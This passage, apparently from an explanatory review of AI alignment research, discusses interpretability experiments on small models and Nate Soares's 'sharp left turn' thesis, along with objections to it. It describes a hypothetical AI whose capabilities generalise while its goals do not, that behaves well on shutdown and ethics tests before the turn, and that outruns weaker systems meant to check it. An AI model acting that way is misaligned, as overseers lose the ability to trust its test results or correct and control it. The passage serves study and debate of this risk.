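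Jacopin describes his failure to find the site in small models as a boundary condition, but he cannot test with his data whether planning needs a larger model. He could directly compare only one pair of sizes. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model responded more strongly to steering than the 1.7-billion-parameter one, though both responses were too weak to change the text. He warns that transcoder quality could distort any such comparison.

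Olsson and colleagues hope that closely studying one phase change whose mechanism can be observed will give general lessons about the sudden appearance of dangerous behaviour. The evidence that three-part circuits grow before they visibly work is one such lesson, but it comes from very small networks and concerns changes during training rather than with model size.

### A sharp change in capability

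Another argument for a break does not depend on new mechanisms. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares predicted a "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point a system will start to work very well far outside the situations it was trained on and master fields such as physics and bioengineering. But its alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue what its developers want, will not extend to the new situations.

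Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that the asymmetry arises because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, which rest on a common logical structure. Nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards what people want. His analogy is human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who enjoy food and sex and invented contraception. He imagines a company that concludes alignment is easy because its systems accept being switched off and answer moral questions well. He thinks good results on such tests before the turn create a false sense of security.

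This leads to much the same conclusion as the four premises, that lessons from weaker systems fail, but it doesn't require the weaker system to lack any circuit. The tests may even be accurate, since the weaker system really does behave well. The turn could come from familiar mechanisms becoming good enough to work in new domains, so continuity of mechanism would be only weak evidence against Soares. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model. He could also imagine changing his mind if systems passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp turn, though he does not specify the thresholds in advance.

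Soares reports a common objection that before a small team could build such a system, a larger organisation such as a state would have a slightly weaker one that could keep it in check. He answers that the one known example, humans, is evidence against this, because they abruptly surpassed other animals on measures such as flight speed. Critics reply that natural selection did not optimise very intelligently, or that culture gave humans their advantage and AI systems would enter a world that already has it.

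The review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* also sets out the opposite thesis, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to assumptions about how autonomous AI systems will be and how much people will supervise them. Evidence about circuits cannot settle how much supervision there will be. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic, though it suggests some approaches that might work.
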